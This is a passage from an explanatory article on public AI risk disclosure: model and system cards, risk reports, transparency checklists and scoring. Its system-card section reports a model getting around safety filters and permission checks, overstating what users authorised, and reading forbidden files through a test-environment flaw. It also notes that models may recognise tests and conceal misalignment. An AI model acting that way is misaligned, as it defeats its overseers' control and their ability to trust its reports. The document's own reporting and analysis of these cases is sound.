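# Public disclosure of AI system risks: documentation, checklists and presumption-based reporting

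## What AI risk disclosure is and what it is meant to do

AI risk disclosure is the publication of information about an AI system's risks, usually by the organisation that builds or uses it. The publisher might be a company releasing a chat assistant, a hospital using software to sort patients, or a government agency listing the AI tools it runs. A typical disclosure covers what the system is for, which tests people ran on it, which harms they found or feared, and what they did in response. Much of this disclosure is voluntary, though California, the European Union and a few other jurisdictions now require some of it.

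The case for disclosure starts from what developers know and people outside the company mostly do not: what data they used to train a model, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI by more than 100 experts, call this an information asymmetry. They accept that companies have some good reasons for secrecy, such as security and intellectual property, but point out that it can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed data. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than the ones they offer the public, so outsiders cannot get the missing information just by testing the public product.

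### Hazard, harm, risk and incident

A harm is damage to people or to things they value: an injury, a lost job, a polluted river or a spell of depression. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability that a harm occurs with its severity. These definitions of hazard and risk come from safety engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers should argue that their most capable systems are safe, applies them to AI.

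*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) takes the same definition of risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards. It also describes an older scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, who split risk into a scenario (what can happen), its likelihood, and its consequences. This split helps readers notice what a disclosure leaves out. A developer may describe a frightening scenario without giving its likelihood, or publish a test score without explaining who would be harmed if the score were bad.

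Some definitions of risk don't require a number. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), which classifies 831 measures for reducing AI risk, defines AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" arising from the development, deployment or use of AI. A harm that nobody has measured is still a risk under this definition. Under the engineering definition it is a risk of unknown size, and an author who has to fill in a probability may be tempted to leave it out. The legal scholar Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that treating AI harms as "risks" is a choice with consequences. Regulation built on risk works best where people can count the harm, and it tends to rest on the assumption that the technology will be used anyway.

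The OECD, an intergovernmental body that sets policy standards, defines an AI incident in *Name it to tame it* as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is closer to a near miss than to the engineers' "source of harm". The engineers' sense is more useful for disclosure because a developer has to describe hazards before any event has taken place.

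### An invented example

Suppose a developer builds a chat assistant, offers it to the public in its own app, and sells access to a tutoring company, which provides it to students. The assistant, both companies and their test figures below are invented. The developer worries about three harms and knows much more about some than others.

Insulting output is the best understood of the risks. Trained raters read 20,000 replies drawn at random from real conversations and marked 12 as insulting, a rate of 6 in 10,000. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 3 and 10 in 10,000. If the assistant sends a million replies a day, roughly 600 would be insulting.

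The second harm is helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the evidence on it is weak. The developer gave a harmless stand-in task to 40 people without laboratory training. Five of the 20 who had the assistant finished, compared with three of the 20 who had only the internet. That is a gain of 10 percentage points, but with so few people, the result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 15 points to a gain of about 35. Even an exact figure would not show how many people would try to make a real weapon, or how many of those would succeed.

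Empirical evidence on this harm has had similar problems. Bengio and colleagues describe one study in which AI systems without safeguards gave substantial help on stand-in tasks, and earlier studies that found little or no effect. They caution that these studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and that the findings become outdated quickly as models improve. Researchers often use harmless tasks because a more realistic test could break national security law or a weapons treaty.

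The third harm is emotional dependence, which the developer in this example has not defined, tested for or collected figures on. Some real-world evidence exists. Bengio and colleagues cite a report in which OpenAI found signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of the users active in a given week, which would be about a million people out of 700 million weekly users. But there is no settled way to measure dependence, so a developer would have to decide what to count before testing for it. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that its young adult participants on average disagreed with the items on existing scales of AI dependence, and that their accounts of their own behaviour did not match some of what those scales count as dependence.

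### Publication, internal records and confidential reports

Disclosure here means information that anyone can read. The developer in the example holds far more than it will ever publish, including raw test results, drafts, and memos about whether to release the system. This material is internal documentation. A confidential report to a regulator is not disclosure either, since the regulator may be unable to pass it on.

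All three appear in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models. When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full text for five years. About every three months, it must also send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. That summary is exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

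OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), allows the company's public disclosures to be "redacted or summarized where necessary". Readers can see where text has been blacked out, so redactions are easier to spot than omissions in a summary.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers publish high-level summaries and give the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. Publishing details of safeguards could help someone evade them, and publishing details of how a company works could help its rivals. But under this arrangement most readers have to trust the summary without seeing the detail behind it.

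Incident reporting is another, separate channel. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) describes it as a process in which companies, users, victims and others who know about an event send information to an institution that oversees AI products. The institution may or may not publish what it receives.

### Who the parties are

Five parties matter, and a disclosure is of different use to each.

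- The developer builds the model or system and usually knows most about it. Developers also read one another's disclosures and can compare safety measures.
- The deployer puts the system to use on or for other people. The tutoring company can use the developer's disclosure to decide whether to buy and which safeguards to add. It also has facts of its own to publish, such as the age of its students and how long they spend talking to the assistant.
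- An affected person is anyone the system's use can harm. A student who reads the disclosure can stop using the assistant, or complain. People who fall ill from a released pathogen may never have heard of it.
- The regulator can use a disclosure to decide where to look first and whether existing rules are enough. Governments also buy AI systems, and need the same information as customers.
- The outside researcher, a category that can include journalists and campaign groups, can repeat the published tests, look for what is missing and compare companies.

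*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, argues that policy should often favour publication over private reporting, because governments have limited resources and citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to identify harms from technology. The report also describes two obstacles. Users may not know that a model powers a product, in which case they will not look for the model's documentation. Companies' terms of service may also forbid researchers from testing safety. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for such testing.

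### Four purposes

Advocates of disclosure want it to do several jobs, and they do not always say which one they have in mind.

One purpose of disclosure is to let people make informed choices. A parent who learns that nobody has tested a tutoring assistant for emotional dependence may pick another product or limit the hours. This works only if the parent sees the information before deciding, understands it, and has an alternative. Informed choice cannot be the reason for publishing weapons risks, because the people who would suffer most from an attack have no such choice to make.

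Outside scrutiny depends less on the ordinary reader, because once a company has published a claim, someone with the right skills can check it and compare later claims with it. Charnock and colleagues give two examples. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered new vulnerabilities. Government testers in Britain and the United States found ways around safeguards after Anthropic and OpenAI gave them non-public versions of their systems. Both examples are good evidence that outsiders catch what insiders miss, but these outsiders had private access to the systems, so neither example shows that a public document would have been enough. Bommasani and colleagues similarly see transparency as a means to accountability that often needs separate verification to work.

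The third purpose is to discipline the discloser, in the hope that an organisation will behave better when it knows it must publish. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to improve their performance when they expected an audit, and they suggest that companies will want to look at least as responsible as their competitors. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". Disclosure can also encourage worse behaviour. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if a company reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, rivals may hurry to do the same. Disclosure can also discourage testing, because a developer that tests for emotional dependence and finds it has to publish bad news that it could have avoided by not testing. It is hard to measure which effect is stronger, since the effects of transparency are often diffuse and indirect.

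Lawmakers can also use disclosures as evidence for future rules. They face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma: if they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work, and if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave people exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement California's law, presents that law as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies design their own risk management and publish the evidence behind it, government bodies check the claims, and later laws can draw on the results.

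These purposes require different documents. The parent needs a page in plain language, and the researcher needs the test method in enough detail to repeat it. The legislator needs every company to answer the same questions every year.

### Three forms

Disclosures come in three main forms. One is a narrative document, such as a model card or system card, in which the developer describes the system and its tests in its own words and tables. The developer of the invented assistant could use such a document to report the 40-person trial along with all the reasons to doubt it.

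A checklist is a set of questions applied to everyone in the same form, with fixed answers, usually yes or no, and a rule for what counts as a yes. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on what they publish, works this way. The answer to "Has the developer tested for emotional dependence?" is no for the assistant.

The last form, presumption-based reporting, relies on a rule that treats something as true once someone shows a simpler fact. For example, a regulator might presume that any assistant that holds long personal conversations with students carries a risk of emotional dependence. The developer could overcome this presumption only by publishing a rebuttal that gives reasons or evidence that the risk is low. If it had not tested for the risk, it would have to run a test, find other grounds, or let the presumption stand.

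## Narrative documents: model cards, system cards and risk reports

A model card is a document in which a developer describes what a model is for, how it was tested, how well it did and where it falls short. Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and colleagues proposed the form in 2019. They had in mind models that do one job, such as detecting smiles in photographs, and wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people so that a good average could not hide poor performance on one group. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, later adopted the card as a text file stored alongside the model. Its template has a section on bias, risks and limitations, but Chae, Kim and colleagues note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) that the section is optional and that developers often write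 little in it.

A system card covers the model together with its safeguards and the product around it, though companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date and assesses the risk they pose together.

### How a developer writes a card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two versions of one model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos, which has looser safeguards, goes to vetted people and organisations.

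Anthropic's staff test several snapshots of the model during training. One of these is a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses their questions about pathogens. The card draws on automated tests, red teaming (in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model), uplift trials (which measure how much the model improves people's performance) and monitoring of how the company itself uses the model. Anthropic runs most of the tests in-house. It compares the results with thresholds in its own policies, decides which safeguards to apply, and publishes the card alongside the model.

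The finished document is more than 200 pages long. It briefly describes the training data and the workers who rate outputs, then covers catastrophic risks, cyberattacks, harmful requests, the model's safety when it acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and its capabilities.

Developers leave most of what they withhold out of these documents without marking the omission. Anthropic describes its training data only in general terms, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text from other models. It may skip expensive work such as uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on an earlier Anthropic card, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Google's document for Gemini 3 Pro kept mentioning tests without giving the results, and that Anthropic's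 150-page card did the same in several places. OpenAI publishes much shorter cards, and in *GPT 5.5* Mowshowitz called one of them "stingy" compared with Anthropic's.

Developers can also edit what outside evaluators contribute to a card. For the Claude Opus 5.5 card of 22 September, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own tests, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR had ten working days of access to the model, under an unpaid agreement. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. It did not try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, or to judge the model's alignment. METR discloses all this, but a reader who only notices its name in the card could assume a broader endorsement.

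Cards can also change after release. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. Several figures had the wrong model's name, and one passage gave the wrong setting for the model's best result on a benchmark. A changelog at the front lists the corrections.

### One card's risk sections

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new one. The September card for Mythos 5.1 gives these results from the automated tests for CB-1:

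| Test | Result | Level Anthropic considers notable |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.81 | above 0.80 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.87 | above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | all five criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | all five criteria for all 10, by at least one method |

Anthropic acknowledges that the DNA test's grading may pass designs that would not work as viruses and reject some valid approaches. It intends to drop the test from future cards.

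Human experts also scored the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. The chemists disagreed in a way that an average would have hidden. Two rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search.

In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an invented crop disease. Two of the teams included experts in plant disease, and the graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said they could not have done the task without the model.

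Anthropic concludes, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not reach CB-2, citing the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. The crop exercise is some evidence against this conclusion, since it suggests that the model can make up for much of a generalist's missing expertise. The card describes the evidence on both sides, so readers can see that the conclusion is a judgement and can disagree with it.

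The CB-1 finding gets weaker further into the document, so someone who reads only the executive summary will come away with more certainty than the tests support. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later it says that it is hard to be fully confident, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having them, as a precaution rather than a finding. After the automated tests, it concludes that the capabilities "may cross" the threshold.

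Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The summary gives no probability for either rating. It reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This and a rarer kind of misconduct together occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The summary omits the number of outputs monitored, so readers cannot calculate the number of events. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have reached, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity.

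Readers have to trust much of this because they can't run the helpful-only version, inspect the monitoring logs or question the red teamers. One of the company's thresholds depends on whether AI has doubled the pace of its own progress. Only people inside the company can measure that directly, although METR's tests were consistent with the company's answer. Readers also depend on the developer to choose the right topics. The mental health part of the card has one heading on suicide and self-harm and another on disordered eating, but none on emotional dependence.

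Three weeks later, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, and found that it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. On the launch page, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic began its safety summary by saying that the model had the best scores of any model to date on its automated alignment audit. Both statements can be true because they describe different tests, but far more people probably read launch pages than system cards.

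### Risk reports

A system card covers a new model and refers to the latest risk report for much of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, covers the company's models and actions up to 15 July. The part on misalignment presents its argument in eight numbered claims, two of which have sub-claims.

Anthropic claims in the report that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the training actually used, and the alignment tests. According to the headings, each makes the problem only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. They would add much less to one another if several relied on the same mistaken assumption. In the limitations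 section, Anthropic admits that models may recognise tests more often and be better at concealment than it believes.

The August report also disclosed a failure that testing the model would not have found. Constantin (2026) recounts in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging. Anthropic later ran another model over the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming.

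This episode is good evidence for narrative reporting, since a company published damaging facts that outsiders could hardly have discovered. It also suggests that readers can miss important findings in long documents. Constantin considers the gap the most serious thing in the report, yet it appeared in the fourth section, and most press coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating. The company published the report about four months after the gap had closed.

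### What studies of cards have found

Large developers write only a small share of all model cards. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 cards on Hugging Face. According to the summary in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the cards varied widely in quality, and developers often left the evaluation and limitations sections empty or incomplete.

Chae and colleagues studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took the 500 most downloaded on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and searched their cards for safety keywords based on a list of risks from NIST, the US standards agency. Of these models, 498 had a card of some kind and 376 had fields specifically about safety. At least one keyword on information security appeared for 288 models, one on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks for 256, and one on harmful bias for 183.

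Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance keywords a card contained. The most widely used models do not have fuller cards, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that users will reward good documentation, at least on this platform. The developer's identity mattered much more than downloads. Cards from Meta and Google tended to have many keywords, and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

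Keyword counts can overstate disclosure because they include any card that contains the word, even if nobody ran a test. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often gave general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content", with no test method, observed failures or account of the conditions in which safeguards fail. Developers also rarely explained how other companies' models had influenced their own, for example by generating training data. Without that explanation, anyone building on a model cannot tell where its safety behaviour comes from.

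*ES-Trace* (2026), a smaller study that used scoring instead of keywords, found a similar pattern. It rated the cards of 26 code-writing models on 20 aspects of ethical sourcing. Developers concentrated on five aspects of model and data governance and largely neglected six others, mostly social or labour-related. Scores again differed mainly between model families, and were about the same for specialised coding models and general-purpose models.

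Google's blog post on the launch of Gemini Flash 2.0 described a safety review by an internal committee. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the post gave no concrete findings, no detailed procedure and none of the benchmarks behind the review. Readers therefore could not judge the result.

According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), most system cards concentrate on the model and also omit the controls around it, such as user authentication, logging, software updates and limits on the number of requests. Anthropic's eleven-month gap was a failure of such controls. The model was the same, but a setting had switched off the filters for one group of users.

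For some harms, the law restricts what developers can test and therefore what they can report. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) examines child sexual abuse images. Deliberately generating such images is illegal in the United States, so developers either test harmless stand-ins or don't test at all. A card may therefore describe precautions without direct test results.

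An experiment by Kale and colleagues also shows why describing precautions may not be enough. They trained image models on pictures of blond people and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The models could then generate blond people with glasses, although no training picture showed both. A model might combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography in the same way. A developer's statement that it removed all abuse images from the training data therefore does not show that the model cannot produce new ones.

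### Attempts at a standard

Several groups have tried to make these documents more uniform, and they disagree about what to standardise.

*AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2023) proposes a template organized around nine categories of risk, from privacy and bias to long-term and existential risk. Sherman and Eisenberg worked at Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance tools, and wanted documents that buyers and regulators without technical training could use. For each category, the profile's writer states whether the risk applies and whether the developer has done anything about it, then describes particular scenarios. Further sections cover formal tests and compliance with laws and standards.

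Sherman and Eisenberg tried the profile template on five products, including Claude and GitHub Copilot, using only public information. An outside author has less reason to leave out facts that would embarrass the developer, but also knows less about the system. The central section of each profile starts with a yes-or-no table of risks and mitigations. Sherman and Eisenberg warn that such a table can mislead because it gives a remote risk the same weight as a likely and immediate one.

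Golpayegani and colleagues proposed AI Cards in 2024, with the EU's AI Act in mind, to standardise the format of these documents. Each card has a visual summary for people and a machine-readable version. A regulator could search a large set of cards for systems with a particular use or risk, which is very slow with ordinary prose.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, covers one narrow subject in more detail. It has 28 criteria in six categories for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, along with examples of good reporting. They argued that existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use the criteria as a checklist while writing their reports, and outsiders can use them to grade the results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used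 them to grade three frontier model reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present software that gathers published test results into a common record and flags what is missing, without asking developers to fill in another form. The record also shows what a score refers to. For example, a reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, may cover only one part of a 500-question version of it.

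Their audit covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and roughly 102,000 results:

- For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting that someone would need to repeat the test.
- In cases where both the developer and an outside party had reported, the outsiders had supplied 16.6% of those settings and the developers practically none.
- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark.
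- When several organisations did report the same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

A difference between the scores on two companies' cards may therefore come from how each company ran the test, and usually nobody else has published a result to check the scores against.

Reuel and colleagues warn that a developer can report its tests completely without having tested thoroughly. The developer in the invented example could get full marks for documentation by recording every detail of its 40-person trial, from the instructions to the time limit, but the trial would still be too small to show whether the assistant helps novices make a weapon.

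Another response to missing documentation is to have AI write it. Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models could draft cards from research papers, using 2,541 models and datasets for which they had also collected code and repository pages. They found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness, so a card with every field filled in may contain more claims that the source does not support. While building their reference cards, they had three different models draft each field independently. The drafts on ethical considerations were unusually similar, which they attributed mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources.

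### The invented assistant in prose

The developer of the invented chat assistant could write its three risk entries like this:

> Trained raters read 20,000 randomly chosen replies from real conversations and marked 12 as insulting. The true rate is probably between 3 and 10 in 10,000. At a million replies a day, that means roughly 300 to 1,000 insulting ones.

> We do not know whether the assistant helps novices make biological weapons. In a trial with a harmless stand-in task, 5 of 20 people with the assistant finished, compared with 3 of 20 with only the internet. The result is compatible with anything from a drop of about 15 percentage points in the completion rate to a gain of about 35. The trial did not measure how many people would attempt to make a real weapon.

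> Some users may become emotionally dependent on the assistant. We have not defined this harm, tested for it or collected figures on it. The lack of results is not evidence that the risk is low.

Each entry includes its own degree of doubt and the reason for it, detail that prose conveys well and a single yes or no would lose.

The same developer could also write that insulting replies make up less than 0.1% of output, that a controlled trial found no statistically significant benefit to novices, and that users should take regular breaks. These statements all fit the facts, and a reader would conclude that the assistant is safe on all three counts. The reader could not tell from the text that the trial was tiny or that nobody had looked for dependence. A standard like STREAM, which sets out which details of a test to report, would help with the trial but not with dependence, because nobody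 tested for it.

Cards are hard to compare even when developers are honest. Suppose the tutoring company is choosing between this assistant and a rival whose card reports that 0.3% of conversations contain an insult, according to an automated classifier. The company cannot tell which assistant is ruder, because one figure counts replies and the other counts conversations, and the classifier may disagree with human raters about what counts as an insult.

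The rival's card might cover dependence with only the sentence "AI companionship can be habit-forming". That would be true of almost any chat assistant, so the tutoring company would learn nothing about this one.

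## Yes-or-no checklists: how they are built and scored

The tutoring company could compare the two assistants more easily if both developers answered the same questions under the same rules. A checklist makes this possible, but how much a reader can learn from a yes depends on choices its author made when designing it.

### The parts of a checklist

Every checklist item needs a question that people can answer yes or no. "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague, because two honest people could know the same facts and disagree. "Did the developer test for emotional dependence before release?" is better, but a developer could still count an informal chat with three users as a test. The checklist therefore needs a rule for what earns a yes, such as requiring the developer to name the measure it used, the number of people it tested and the result. Whoever writes the checklist also has to decide who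 judges the evidence and whether to require a link to a public document, accept the developer's word or set a standard in between.

Partial answers are harder to score. Suppose the developer tested adults but not students. Counting this as a no gives the developer the same score as one that tested nobody, and counting it as a yes hides the gap. A "partial" option is more accurate, but developers may choose it whenever a no would be embarrassing. Asking about adults and students separately avoids the problem but makes the checklist longer.

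Adding up the answers is optional. A total lets readers rank companies quickly, but whoever writes the checklist then has to decide how much each yes counts.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of this index, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. Each edition has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, worth one point each. Companies earn points for publishing information, so a company with a dangerous model can still score well.

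The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), divides the indicators into three groups. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Each indicator has a name, a short definition, notes on what earns the point and an example of a good enough answer.

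The researchers deal with partial answers about risk by splitting the question into separate indicators. A company earns one point if it tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. It earns another if it also published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Four of the 13 companies got the first point, and only IBM got the second.

The 2025 scoring took place in several steps:

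1. The researchers contacted 23 companies and asked each to write a report on its flagship model, covering all 100 indicators. Seven did so.
2. The researchers wrote reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. They also had an AI agent search for information and checked what it found.
3. Two researchers separately gave each answer a 0 or a 1, then settled their disagreements by discussion.
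4. Each company received its scores and had a week to give a first response. Many then exchanged emails or held meetings with the researchers.
5. The researchers fixed the final scores and published the reports.

When companies contested their scores, they clarified, corrected or updated their answers on about 19 indicators on average and gained almost 10 points. For the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) accepted only information that was already public by a fixed date, and the eight companies that contested their scores gained 1.25 points on average.

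The companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 scored about twice as high as the others, partly because they could reveal things the researchers could not find, such as how they organise their staff. They may also be more open in general, since they averaged 4.6 points on six indicators that depend on public information, such as terms of use, while the others averaged 3.5. A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, that it would not spend time on the index, or both. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

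The 2025 scores run from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95 for IBM, with an average of about 41. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only the four mentioned above published tests of risks. None adequately reported how much the training data overlapped with the test questions, although overlap can make a model look better than it is. Someone reading 13 separate system cards could easily miss that they all left this information out.

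Companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged more than twice the score of those that also serve consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the model's risks. They put Amazon in the business group, but it scored only 39.

The rules for a yes have sometimes been generous. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues usually rounded half-points up, and they gave companies a point for openly stating that they did not share the information. They warned that companies could exploit this by explaining why they withheld information instead of disclosing it. By 2025 such explanations were common. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators. But an explanation did not always earn the point. Google gave a paragraph of reasons for withholding the amount of computing power it used in training,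 but only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned the point for that indicator.

For the indicator on risk tests, IBM reported its model's scores on seven kinds of harm, including 0.87 for deception and 0.81 for leaking personal information, where higher is better. These scores tell readers more than the checklist result does, because IBM would have earned the same single point with very low scores.

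### Why the average fell in 2025

| Edition | Companies | Average | Range | Who wrote the reports | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 12 to 54 | The researchers, from public documents | The original 100 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 33 to 85 | The companies | The same 100 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 14 to 95 | Seven companies; the researchers for six | 55 new, 36 derived from old ones, 9 unchanged |

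AI companies appeared to become much more open in 2024 and then much more secretive. The rise is easier to interpret than the fall because *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators and the same rules for a yes, although companies now wrote the reports. On average, they revealed information on 16.6 indicators that had not been public before, so readers did learn more. Some of the rise may also come from companies pointing to public information that the researchers had missed in 2023. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, but OpenAI gained only one.

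Much of the 17-point fall in 2025 comes from a change in which companies the researchers scored. Five developers from 2024, which had averaged about 63, dropped out. Four joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), with an average of about 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 6 points, from about 55 to about 49. Most of that drop came from Mistral, which fell from 55 to 18. The other eight fell by about 2 points on average, though their individual scores changed very differently. IBM rose by 31 points and Writer by 16, while Meta fell by 29 and OpenAI by 14.

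Some indicators also became stricter because the old rules had given points for useless answers. Previously a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. Wan and colleagues relaxed other requirements. For many kinds of data they ask only for the five largest sources, and a company that lacks a figure can earn the point by naming the supplier that has it.

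Some companies stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither did so in 2025. Meta still named the type of chip it used, but no longer said how many. Mistral's case is less clear, because the researchers scored a downloadable model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025, when Mistral did not write its own report.

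These examples show that some disclosure got worse, but not how much of the 6-point fall is due to worse disclosure. Measuring that would require scoring the 2025 reports against the 2024 rules. The evidence for a real decline is fairly strong for Meta and OpenAI, which wrote their own reports in both years and stopped disclosing specific facts, but much weaker for the industry as a whole.

### What equal weights hide

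Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for testing its model's risks before release. It gets no credit for anything outside the 100 indicators. In 2025 Anthropic scored 46 and OpenAI 35, although Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI had disclosed significantly more about its models' effects on users' mental health, which no indicator covered.

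The invented assistant and its rival show how equal weights can mislead a buyer. Suppose the tutoring company uses this five-item checklist:

| Question | Assistant | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer publish a rate of insulting output? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it test whether the system helps novices make biological weapons? | Yes | No |
| Did it test for emotional dependence? | No | No |
| Does it publish a log of changes to the system? | No | Yes |
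| Does it publish its terms of use? | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | **3 of 5** | **3 of 5** |

The two developers have the same total, but one has not kept a public log of changes and the other has not checked whether its product helps people make weapons. The assistant's small, inconclusive weapons trial earned the same yes as a thorough one would have.

If the weapons question were worth five points and the others one each, the assistant would score 7 out of 9 and the rival 3. Those scores better reflect what matters, but reasonable people could disagree about whether the question should be worth two points, five or twenty. A high total could also distract the tutoring company from the missing dependence test, which might matter more to its students than the weapons test. Some questions could instead be compulsory, so that a no on any of them fails the whole checklist. The simplest remedy is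 to publish every answer next to the score, as the index does.

### Canada's points and impact levels

Canada's federal government uses weights, and the result has consequences. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a compulsory questionnaire for departments that plan to automate decisions, or parts of decisions, about people. The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw score:

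| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Total** | **65** | **169** |

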